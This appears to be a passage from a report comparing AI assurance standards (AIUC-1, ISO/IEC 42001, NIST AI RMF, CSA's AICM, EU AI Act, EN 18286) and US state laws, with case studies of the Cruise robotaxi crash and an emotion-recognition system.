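Other parts of AIUC-1 rely more on documents. C002 covers the company's own testing before release. myctrl.tools' *Conduct pre-deployment testing* lists the typical evidence for it as results with severity ratings, a risk assessment, and signed approvals with reasons. An auditor can check all of these, though the company again decides which results are good enough to approve. Flagging risky outputs for human review, monitoring risk categories and letting people intervene in real time are all optional.

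For catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, the main evidence is the model developer's own test results, and AIUC-1 does not specify what those results must be. This is understandable, because a company that rents a model could hardly run such tests itself. But a buyer worried about catastrophic risk would have to consult the developer's claims and reviews like METR's. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter that praises AIUC-1's third-party testing, calls the standard's safety domain "incredibly opaque and subjective".

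### What the measured gaps mean

CSA has counted how many of its 247 controls have a full counterpart ("no gap"), a partial one, or none ("full gap") in each of five frameworks. Bregkou gives these results.

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, a German catalogue for AI cloud services | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
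| AIUC-1, second quarter of 2026 | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |
| EU AI Act | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |
| AI RMF with its Generative AI Profile | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |

The AICM has many controls on matters like data centres, encryption keys and business continuity, so a framework that omits them scores badly even if it covers safety well. Bregkou explains that NIST leaves infrastructure security to other publications. The 45% figure therefore does not mean that the AI RMF misses 45% of what matters for AI safety.

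This effect is large in AIUC-1's figures. Of the 104 controls that AIUC-1 does not cover at all, 97 concern ordinary company security, which AIUC deliberately leaves to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, a common form of audit for service companies. Of the 150 controls that remain without those 97, AIUC-1 fully covers 70 (47%), partly covers 73 (49%) and misses 7 (5%).

The figure for ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, may be too high. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping* (2025), a draft for the first version of the matrix, supplemented ISO/IEC 42001 with two information security standards, ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002. If CSA kept this approach for version 1.1, a company with only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have less coverage than the table suggests.

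The counts also measure only how much of CSA's matrix the other frameworks cover, not how much of MEASURE 2.6 a company achieves by applying the matrix. And they give every control equal weight, much as Larkfield's average counted the missing off switch the same as the inventory.

For example, one of AIUC-1's seven remaining gaps concerns testing how a company responds to AI incidents. CSA has a control for this, but the version of AIUC-1 that Bregkou compared did not. AIUC-1's July release requires plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and suggests that companies be able to freeze the system. It does not require a drill, so Larkfield could meet these requirements with a plan that nobody had ever tried. Yet in its response to the FSB, AIUC recommends that financial institutions test whether staff can pause an agent.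 For an agent that pays out money, this gap probably matters more than dozens of gaps on the physical security of data centres.

It would be more useful to list serious hazards and count how many have a specified test, sample size and threshold. Neither the AICM nor AIUC-1 would do well on that count, because both mostly let companies set the thresholds or do not publish them.

### Who writes and sells the criteria

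The people who write criteria often earn money when companies use them. CSA is a non-profit, but it sells training and certificate exams, and it runs the registry. Schellman can sell the same client an ISO/IEC 42001 audit and an AIUC-1 audit. Two of Brundage's co-authors work for AIUC and one for UL Solutions, a testing company.

AIUC has the greatest conflict of interest. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also points out that the vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent and tools the certification covers.

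AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if they certified bad agents, because their insurance business would bear the losses. Rune Kvist, another co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that insurers played a similar role when they helped create product-testing laboratories and crash tests for cars. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies," he said.

AIUC has started selling such policies. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a policy for the voice-AI company ElevenLabs covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks. This gives AIUC some incentive to test for those failures honestly, and no ISO/IEC 42001 certifier has an equivalent incentive.

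But traditional insurers back the policies, so AIUC presumably doesn't bear the full cost of a claim. The incentive also depends on what a policy covers. An insurer has good reason to care about refund fraud, which would lead to regular claims, but less reason to care about harm to people who never claim or about a catastrophe whose losses would far exceed the policy limit. Insurance is therefore a more convincing safeguard for AIUC-1's tests of hallucinations than for its requirements on weapons.

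AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the FSB and advised against relying on a small number of assurance providers or testing methods. The disclosure is welcome, but AIUC could gain more credibility by publishing its pass marks and letting another laboratory repeat a sample of its tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

### Why the general standards stay general

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF can fairly say that these documents have a different purpose. NIST meant its framework to suit every organisation. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) reports that NIST spent 18 months on it, with extensive comments from government, industry and civil society. A threshold for undeserved refunds would have been useless to most of those groups, and they would never have agreed on thresholds for every hazard.

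General requirements also last longer. ISO/IEC 42001 has had the same requirements since December 2023, while AIUC updates its standard every quarter and has already retired two requirements. Frequent updates help auditors keep up with new attacks, but two agents certified six months apart may have met different requirements. AIUC sensibly recommends that every assurance record identify the version of the criteria used.

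This is a good reason to keep the standard general, but it doesn't justify using a general requirement as if it were a test. An organisation can write its own specific criteria within the general standard. Larkfield could adopt its refund criterion as its documented method for validating the agent under A.6.2.4. If it then skipped a quarterly test, or released a new version after a failed test, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could record a nonconformity without deciding what makes a refund agent safe. Larkfield would still decide whether 1% is the right limit.

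## Testing the system itself: a robotaxi and an emotion recogniser

Larkfield's refund criterion depends on somebody attacking the agent and counting the failures. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit doesn't require the auditors to do this, so an assessor who wants to judge a system has to add something, and two studies do so in different ways. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) maps each finding of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit to the part of a robot or vehicle it concerns. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tested an AI system that recognises emotions in faces, repaired it and tested it again.

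Neither study does the whole job. CEDAR-42001 includes no tests of the machine, and the emotion study does not assess an organisation.

### From an audit finding to a part of the machine

CEDAR-42001 is for AI systems that act physically, such as self-driving cars. Surve and colleagues split clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 questions, one for each requirement. For each question, an assessor records the evidence, judges how far it satisfies the requirement, and notes how serious a failure would be. Software then checks 26 rules in order, and the first rule that fits determines the finding: conformity, an opportunity for improvement, a minor or major nonconformity, or "not assessed".

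A second stage leaves that finding alone and adds four things to the row:

- **Maturity.** The assessor scores the practice from 0 to 4 on traceability, consistent operation, monitoring, improvement and coordination across the system. The software converts the scores into one of five levels (Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Managed, Optimised) and identifies what is holding the practice back.
- **Location.** The assessor assigns the finding to governance or to one of seven layers of the machine: physical action, sensing, data processing, communication, AI decisions, task execution and human supervision. Some findings span several layers.
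- **Target.** The software sets a higher minimum level for practices whose failure could do more harm.
- **Action.** The software recommends what to do next, based on the finding and the other entries.

One row, from the method's application to a robotaxi crash, looks like this in plain words.

| Entry | Question 113 |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Clause 8.1, on controlling operations |
| Subject | How the car behaved after a collision |
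| Finding | Major nonconformity |
| Location | AI decisions |
| Scores | Traceability 2, operation 1, monitoring 1, improvement 0, coordination 1 |
| Level | Initial |
| Held back by | Improvement |
| Minimum target | Managed, three levels higher |
| Kind of action | Validate the control logic and make the car stay still or fail safely |

Question 87, on communication, also received a major nonconformity. An ordinary list of findings would show both problems with the same grade. The extra entries place question 87 under governance, where the remedy is better disclosure and accountability, so a manager can see that different people need to fix the two problems.

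The software always produces the same output from the same entries. But an assessor's entries are judgements, and Surve and colleagues have not tested whether two assessors would make the same judgements. The method therefore does not make the standard's requirements audit-grade.

### An invented company

Surve and colleagues wrote the records of a fictional robot maker, Meridian Robotics, to compare ordinary findings with the enriched ones. Meridian is good at traditional safety, with an independent emergency stop and validated stopping distances for its robots. It is worse at managing AI. It does not monitor how its models perform in service, and its management system does not cover the network that carries stop commands to the robots.

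Of the 159 rows, 143 (89.9%) conformed. The other 16 were eight minor nonconformities, seven major ones and one opportunity for improvement. Only 49 of the 143 conforming rows (34.3%) reached the "high" band, which requires an average of at least 2.5 for monitoring, improvement and coordination. Under four other definitions of "high", the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%.

These percentages show that a company can meet a requirement with a practice it hardly monitors or improves, which a count of nonconformities would not reveal. They are not evidence about real companies, because the researchers wrote Meridian's records, scored them and defined the bands.

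The method also shares the standard's focus on organisations. The assessor assigned 127 of the 159 rows to governance, leaving 32 for the robots' seven layers combined. A dangerous sensor fault will appear in those rows only if it has left some trace in the company's records.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw the pedestrian in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car ran the pedestrian over, stopped, and then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath.

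Surve and colleagues applied their method to the public record of the crash. They could assess only 51 of the 159 questions. Fifty received nonconformities and one conformed. The problems fell into four places:

- governance, where Cruise had failed to disclose and escalate what happened;
- sensing, where the car lost track of the pedestrian's position;
- AI decisions, where the car pulled over when it should have stayed still;
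- human supervision, where remote staff could not step in before the car moved.

The wheels did the harm, but the weaknesses were mostly elsewhere. That is useful to know when deciding what to fix.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events in the crash from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian, in view of the Cruise car's camera |
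| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the Cruise car's lane; braking now would avoid contact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software sends commands to steer and brake |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software wrongly registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet |

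An audit row can record that remote staff had too little time to intervene, but the car's data shows that they had a twentieth of a second. This suggests making the car wait for a person's approval, since even a ten-second wait would have given the staff time to look.

The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so the car apparently behaved as designed. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) listed 950 affected units and estimated that all of them had the defect.

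Ordinary driving would have been a poor way to find this problem. According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, Cruise estimated that a similar collision could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, its cars would have had to drive about 30 million miles for a 95% chance of at least one such collision. If someone had anticipated the scenario, a staged test with a dummy lying in front of the car could have exposed the problem much sooner.

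### What hindsight can prove

The Cruise application shows that the method has a suitable category for each failure in a complicated accident. This result has some value, because a scheme that could not distinguish a sensing failure from a disclosure failure would have failed even this test.

The assessment does not show that the method would have warned anyone in advance. The assessors already knew the outcome, and Surve and colleagues acknowledge that the same public sources informed both their scores and their interpretation. Accident reports also concentrate on what went wrong, which explains why 50 of 51 answers were nonconformities. Answers to the other 108 questions might have shown that the company was otherwise well run, or that its problems were even worse.

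The case also provides no evidence about certification. ISO published the standard two months after the crash, so Cruise could not have held a certificate then.

A fairer trial would use records that several robotaxi companies had sealed before any accident. Assessors who did not know what happened next would score these records. Researchers would then check whether low scores, for example on human supervision, came before failures of human supervision. Surve and colleagues themselves call for studies with several assessors, real management systems and independent technical findings.

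### How the Fraunhofer catalogue builds an argument

CEDAR-42001's questions are about a company, but Autischer and colleagues started from the system. They used a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, with criteria for assessing a particular AI application. The catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), divides the assessment into six dimensions: reliability, fairness, transparency, data protection, safety and security, and autonomy and control (how tasks and decisions are split between people and the AI).

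The assessor first rates how much damage a failure in each dimension could do. The assessor can skip any dimension rated low, but reliability can never be rated low. For each remaining dimension, the assessor identifies the risks, sets objectives and chooses criteria for deciding whether the system meets them. The developer then supplies documents, test reports or process descriptions as evidence.

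The last step is a written argument that the evidence satisfies the criteria. It has to address any remaining risks and any conflicts between dimensions, such as when publishing details about a model makes it easier to attack.

The catalogue contains no universal pass thresholds, because a threshold that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. The developer has to propose a threshold and justify it. This is more demanding than control A.6.2.4 in ISO/IEC 42001, under which a company can document its criteria without defending them. However, two assessors could still disagree about whether the developer's justification is good enough.

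### Repairing an emotion recogniser

The system in the study is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam records a viewer's face and the plot of a film changes with the viewer's emotions. The software classifies facial expressions as anger, fear, calm or surprise.

In an earlier attempt, described in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) worked only from documents. They rated four dimensions as medium risk and examined two of them, reliability and fairness. They concluded that reliability could be certified with better testing and documentation, but that fairness could not, because nobody had defined which groups to compare or how. Nobody could fix the problems they found because the original developers had moved on.

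For the 2026 study, the researchers rebuilt the software so they could test and change it. They then trained a larger network on more pictures, labelled the faces by gender, race and age, and added altered copies of the pictures that imitated bad lighting, blur and head coverings.

| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence in its answers | About 27% | 78.7% |
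| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not reported | 69.8% and 66.2% |
| Accuracy for Caucasian, Asian and African-American faces | Not reported | Nearly 70%, 67% and 62% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not reported | 45.6% |
| Accuracy on blurred pictures | Not reported | 54.9% |

The most surprising result was the original's low confidence. Confidence is the probability a system assigns to its chosen answer, so an even spread across four emotions would give 25%. Entropy measures how even the spread is, and its maximum for four options is about 1.39. The original was right about half the time, but it assigned almost equal probability to all four emotions. The earlier assessment missed the low confidence because the documents had reported accuracy instead.

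Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved version met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. Its accuracy exceeded their minimum of 60%, and they considered the gaps between groups acceptable. They also found that the catalogue worked well as a guide during development, when they could still change the system in response to its questions.

The two accuracy figures come from different sets of pictures, so the difference between them is only a rough measure of improvement. The paper gives no reason for choosing 60%, and accuracy is below that for people aged 70 or over and for blurred pictures. The researchers could not find more training pictures of older people and noted that this group was not the installation's main audience. They accepted the blur result because the installation's operators can control picture quality.

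Higher confidence is not necessarily an improvement either. If the confidence figure is an average over the test pictures, the new version is about ten percentage points more confident than it is accurate. The catalogue has a risk area for unrealistic estimates of uncertainty. A better criterion would be that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right.

The researchers also chose the thresholds, made the repairs and judged the result, and they acknowledge that an independent certifier would add validation. They did not assess the other two medium-risk dimensions, autonomy and data protection. They say their self-certification is useful preparation for the legal duties on high-risk systems but does not satisfy them.

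### What records show and what tests show

The standard was most useful in the Cruise analysis for examining human failures. Koopman reports that the remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, while Cruise's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. The company then failed to volunteer the information. No test of the car could have revealed these failures, but an auditor could have found the communication weakness beforehand by asking how a report from the remote staff would reach the crisis team.

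ISO/IEC 42001 contributed nothing directly to the emotion study. An auditor applying the standard might well have accepted the original documentation, which included accuracy figures and tables of correct and incorrect answers, if the developer's own procedure required nothing more.

An assessor can tell from records that a test is missing, as happened with fairness in the 2025 assessment, but finding that the improved system does much worse on older people's faces required running the test. An assessor could sensibly start with the records to decide what to test, as Surve and colleagues intend with their method.

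### Results that go out of date

One objection to testing systems is that the results go out of date. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, records that Cruise fixed the collision fault with a software update to its supervised test fleet, and that it would repair the driverless cars before they returned to service. Once a car was updated, any earlier test of how it behaved after a collision applied only to the old software. Cruise later recalled 1,194 vehicles over a different fault, unexpected braking, which Smart Cities Dive reports was also in older software.

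Test results can also go out of date even if the system isn't updated. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of face-recognition software trained before the COVID-19 pandemic and then used on people in masks.

The proposed assessment covers the developer's plans for handling change as well as the system itself. The developer sets intervals for new tests according to how fast conditions are likely to change. For example, a system that detects road users might need a yearly test on new types of vehicle, such as e-scooters. The developer also defines which results would trigger a full reassessment. After retraining, it tests the system on both old and new data to check whether the system has got worse at anything it used to do well. If the system no longer meets its targets, the developer must inform users and, if necessary, update it or shut it down in a controlled way.

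Before release, an assessor using the catalogue mainly judges whether such plans would be adequate. At each surveillance audit, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can then check whether the developer followed the plans, and whether the version identified in each test report is the one the company released.

This works well for faults that somebody already knows how to test for. It would not have been enough for Cruise, where, according to Koopman, staff called the situation the car had faced an "insane hypothetical". Requiring a company to repeat all its tests after every update does not help if those tests never included the dangerous situation. Clause 10.2, on corrective action, can help only after something has gone wrong. To find such a fault before anyone gets hurt, the company needs outside testers who are free to invent situations that its own engineers consider absurd.

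## The EU AI Act: why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Most of its duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, meaning companies that develop such a system, or have it developed, and then sell it in the EU or put it into use there under their own name. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, score people's creditworthiness or recognise emotions, as well as those used as safety components of products such as lifts.

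An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove that a provider complies with the Act, because only a harmonised standard has anything like that effect, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one.

### Presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements are general. For example, it requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate but gives no figure for accuracy. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said that it asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

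From then on, authorities presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the legal duties that the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). An authority that disagrees has to show why. A provider can comply without following the standard, but it then has to show that its own method satisfies each duty.

In its 2025 request for standards, the European Commission limits the presumption of conformity to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". Complying with a standard on event logs therefore creates no such presumption for the human oversight requirements.

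Harmonised standards can also spare a manufacturer an outside assessment, because some EU product laws let manufacturers who follow them assess their own products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI. But the manufacturer must also have followed harmonised standards, or specifications from the Commission, for all the Act's requirements on the AI system itself. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not count towards this.

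### Whose risks matter

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out what these standards need to contain. Documents that contain only guidance and recommendations cannot provide a presumption of conformity, which rules out the AI RMF.

ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, but the JRC has two objections to existing international AI standards. These standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. They also focus on the organisation, while the Act applies to each AI system. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (Pötsch, 2024) cites an earlier JRC report, which found that ISO/IEC 42001 does not directly address the Act's specific requirements.

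The first objection is slightly unfair to ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard's impact assessment starts from the people a system could affect. But the organisation still decides how much harm to accept. Suppose a bank's credit-scoring model wrongly turns down 600 of the 5,000 creditworthy people over 60 who apply each year. A €300,000 redesign would halve that number. The bank loses about €200 in profit on each wrongly rejected applicant, so the redesign would earn back only 300 × €200 = €60,000 a year.

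Under ISO/IEC 42001, the bank could describe the harm in its impact assessment, take it into account and still conclude that the remaining risk meets its criteria. An auditor would have little reason to object unless the decision broke another law. Article 9 of the Act requires the bank to reduce such risks through design as far as technically feasible. The redesign is feasible, so the bank would find it hard to defend rejecting it on cost alone.

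### Quality management: Article 17

Article 17 requires a provider to have a quality management system and lists what the system must include. The table compares that list with ISO/IEC 42001, using the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). "Met" means that a company applying the clauses and controls shown should already have what the duty requires.

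| Duty under Article 17 | Closest part of ISO/IEC 42001 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment | None | Missing |
| Design, development and quality control | A.6.1.3, A.6.2.3 | Met |
| Procedures for testing, and how often to test | A.6.2.4 | Met |
| Technical standards the provider applies, and how it covers any gaps in them | None | Missing |
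| Data management | A.4.3, A.7 | Met |
| Risk management as Article 9 requires | Clauses 6.1 and 8.2 to 8.4 | Partly met |
| Monitoring after the system goes on sale | A.6.2.6 | Partly met: no check that the system still complies with the Act |
| Reporting serious incidents to authorities | A.8.4, A.8.5 | Partly met: no legal deadlines |
| Communication with authorities, customers and others | Clause 7.4, A.8 | Partly met: the company largely decides whom to tell |
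| Record-keeping | Clause 7.5 | Met |
| Resources | Clause 7.1, A.4 | Met |
| Responsibilities of managers and staff | Clause 5.3, A.3.2 | Met |

In total, six duties are met, four are partly met and two are not met. Apart from risk management, the gaps mostly concern the law itself and dealings with authorities, so a well-run company could fill many of them with a few new procedures. A company would do worse if it had left out some of these controls, or if its certificate did not cover the department that makes the high-risk system.

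### Risk management: Article 9

The gaps under Article 9 matter more for safety.

| Duty under Article 9 | Closest part of ISO/IEC 42001 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout each system's life | Clauses 8.2 and 8.3 | Partly met: the company repeats its risk assessment, but can cover several systems in one |
| Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Clause 6.1.4, A.5.4 | Partly met: covers effects on people in more general terms |
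| Evaluate risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse | Clause 6.1.4 | Met |
| Reassess risks using data from monitoring after sale | Clause 8.2, A.6.2.6 | Partly met: requires both activities, but no explicit link between them |
| Reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible | Clause 6.1.3 | Missing: the company may accept any risk that meets its criteria |
| Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, for each hazard and overall | Clause 6.1.3 | Partly met: managers use the company's own criteria |
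| Test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | A.6.2.4 | Partly met: the company can justify leaving this control out |
| Consider children and other vulnerable groups | Guidance on A.5.4 | Partly met: guidance only |

Article 9 contains no numerical limit for acceptable risk either, and the provider makes the first judgement. But an authority can reject that judgement.

The JRC wants a harmonised standard on risk management to require providers to test their safety measures with suitable metrics and thresholds. It accepts that a general standard may be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system, and wants providers to show that the ones they choose are appropriate. Even with such a standard, assessors could disagree about whether the bank had shown that its thresholds were appropriate, as they could under the Fraunhofer catalogue.

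### From prEN 18286 to EN 18286

ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit Article 17, so the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote their own standard. Their AI committee, JTC 21, released a draft, prEN 18286, for comment in October 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN-CENELEC adopted the final version, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October.

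The two systems differ most clearly in purpose. In the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), "quality" can be understood as compliance with all the Act's requirements on providers, while an ISO/IEC 42001 system serves the AI objectives the company sets, subject to its other obligations.

The draft also fills most of the gaps in the first table. It has separate clauses on legal compliance strategy, changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. It also covers risks to the management system's functioning and risks from the product in separate clauses, so a provider cannot easily treat a missed internal audit and a dangerous output as the same kind of problem. An annex describes how to consult affected people about fundamental rights, though it is only guidance.

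The legal basis for the Article 17 presumption is slightly unclear. The Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15. But the 2026 amendments also mention a presumption for the part of the Act that contains Article 17, and *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* says the draft is intended to provide one. Providers can probably rely on the presumption, since the Commission has cited the standard.

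EN 18286 does not do the same for Article 9. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first in a set of standards that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. A bank that followed EN 18286 in full would have to show separately that it had reduced the risk to applicants over 60.

### The new timetable

The high-risk duties were originally due to start applying in August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed them, partly because the standards were late:

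- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and emotion recognition.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices.

A system already on the market or in use by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The bank could therefore avoid Article 9 for some time by introducing its model in 2027 and making no significant changes to the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

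The amendments also make Article 17 easier for smaller companies to meet by letting them scale their quality management systems to their size. These companies must still be rigorous enough for their AI systems to comply, so a company with 20 employees could use shorter procedures but could not skip its safety tests.

### General-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties under the Act. The JRC notes that the Commission's request for standards excluded these duties, so EN 18286 was not written for them. These developers can follow a code of practice instead.

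Commitment 8 of the code covers who is responsible for systemic risks, the large-scale risks of the most capable models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that developers must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must also provide enough resources, including computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

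Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the AI RMF seems to have a formal role here. A certified developer will have assigned responsibilities under clause 5.3, but not necessarily these four. Both documents can still influence how a developer organises the work, as OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework.

### What the certificate is still worth

Pötsch sees ISO/IEC 42001 as a foundation for the Act's duties on risk and quality management, though it does not cover all of them. He argues that a company can add AI management with minimal effort by building on its existing risk processes for information security. He compared documents and did not measure any company's effort, but his view fits the first table, where half the duties are met. A company without a management system would first have to decide who is responsible for what, train people and set up its records.

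Pötsch also proposed that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard with the Act's requirements added. This could have helped German companies prepare for the Act, but a national standard would not by itself give them a presumption of conformity. EN 18286 has since made the proposal less necessary.

A company does not need a second management system for EN 18286. According to the draft, providers can build its requirements into their existing processes, as a medical device maker might do with its quality system. An annex matches the draft's clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified company can start by looking up what it already has.

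The same work can serve several laws. Dhiman proposes a single set of controls and evidence for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the Act, with a bank's credit-scoring system and a tool that helps doctors make decisions as worked examples. The bank could use one test report for all three. Nobody has yet tested the approach in a long-term field study, and Dhiman says certification cannot replace legal conformity. The 2026 amendments to the Act give a more concrete example of work that serves two laws. They move machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. Until machinery has its own AI standards, however, following the AI Act's standards will also bring a presumption of conformity under machinery law.

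Defenders of certification are therefore right that it is useful preparation, and a company that already has a certificate has good reason to keep it. A company that has implemented neither standard, and mainly wants to sell a high-risk system in the EU, would do better to start with EN 18286. It could apply for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate later if its customers ask for one.

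## Texas and Colorado: following a framework as a legal defence

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, can help a company avoid liability if it follows NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. In the EU, a standard gives a company a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed and cited it, but the Texas act requires no such review. Colorado legislators wrote a stricter defence in 2024 that named both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, but they repealed it before it took effect.

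### The Texas defence

The Texas Act mostly bans deliberate misuse. For example, nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Unequal results alone do not prove intent to discriminate. Only the attorney general can sue under these rules, and a court decides whether the defendant is liable.

To use the defence, the company must have discovered the violation in one of four ways: feedback from someone who believes there is a violation, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. Only a company that relies on an internal review must also substantially comply with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework for AI.

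Suppose a manager at a Texas recruitment agency sets its AI screening tool to reject applicants over 55. An internal review compares rejection rates by age and finds the setting. If the attorney general sues, the agency must show two things to use the defence: that the review found the violation, and that the agency substantially complied with a recognised framework. If outside testers had found the setting, or a rejected applicant had complained, the agency would not need to show that it complied with a framework.

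A court would probably require an internal review as well as substantial compliance, because the provision ends with the words "an internal review process", which would be pointless if compliance alone were enough. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), however, presents substantial compliance alone as a safe harbour.

The attorney general must notify a company before suing it. If the company fixes the violation within 60 days, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general cannot sue. A company that acts quickly will therefore seldom need the defence. The defence matters most to companies that did not or could not fix the violation. The Texas Legislature did not require a company to fix the violation, or to find it before the attorney general does, in order to use the defence. Under a literal reading of the Act, the agency could find the manager's setting, leave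 it in place and still escape a penalty, though a court might well refuse to read the Act that way.

### Colorado named both documents, then neither

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make or help make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a loan. Companies using such systems would have needed a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework. Whether a programme was reasonable would also have depended on the company's size, its systems and the sensitivity of its data.

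The defence was stricter. A company had to discover and cure the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review. Apart from the violation, it also had to comply with both the latest AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone would not have been enough. The company could instead comply with another recognised framework that was at least substantially equivalent to the Act's own requirements, or with one that the attorney general had designated. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably not have qualified as equivalent, because the Act required companies to let people appeal against decisions and the standard does not.

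No company ever used this defence. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Colorado postponed the Act from February to June 2026, and the Act faced a federal lawsuit and heavy criticism from industry. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which left the original "never implemented" (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. When the bill passed, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a pending challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could still delay it. The new law names no risk framework and provides no defence for following one. Companies must tell people when they use automated technology in an important decision, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, and keep records for three years.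 People can also ask for a human review, which the company must provide to the extent commercially reasonable.

An auditor can check most of these duties much more easily than conformity with a framework. For the 30-day duty, the auditor compares the date of each decision with the date of the explanation. Human review is harder to check because the reviewer must not simply default to the system's output, and a signature does not show whether the reviewer considered the case.

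| | Texas, in force | Colorado's 2024 Act, repealed | Colorado's new Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for the defence | Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework | AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, an equivalent, or one the attorney general designates | None |
| Compliance with it | Substantial | "In compliance" | No such defence |
| Fixing the violation | Not a stated condition of the defence | Required for the defence | Can prevent a lawsuit if done within 60 days of notice |
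| Who must prove the defence | Not stated | The company | No such defence |

Colorado's attorney general offers the 60 days to cure a violation only if a cure seems possible, and can withhold them for knowing or repeated violations. The right to cure expires in 2030.

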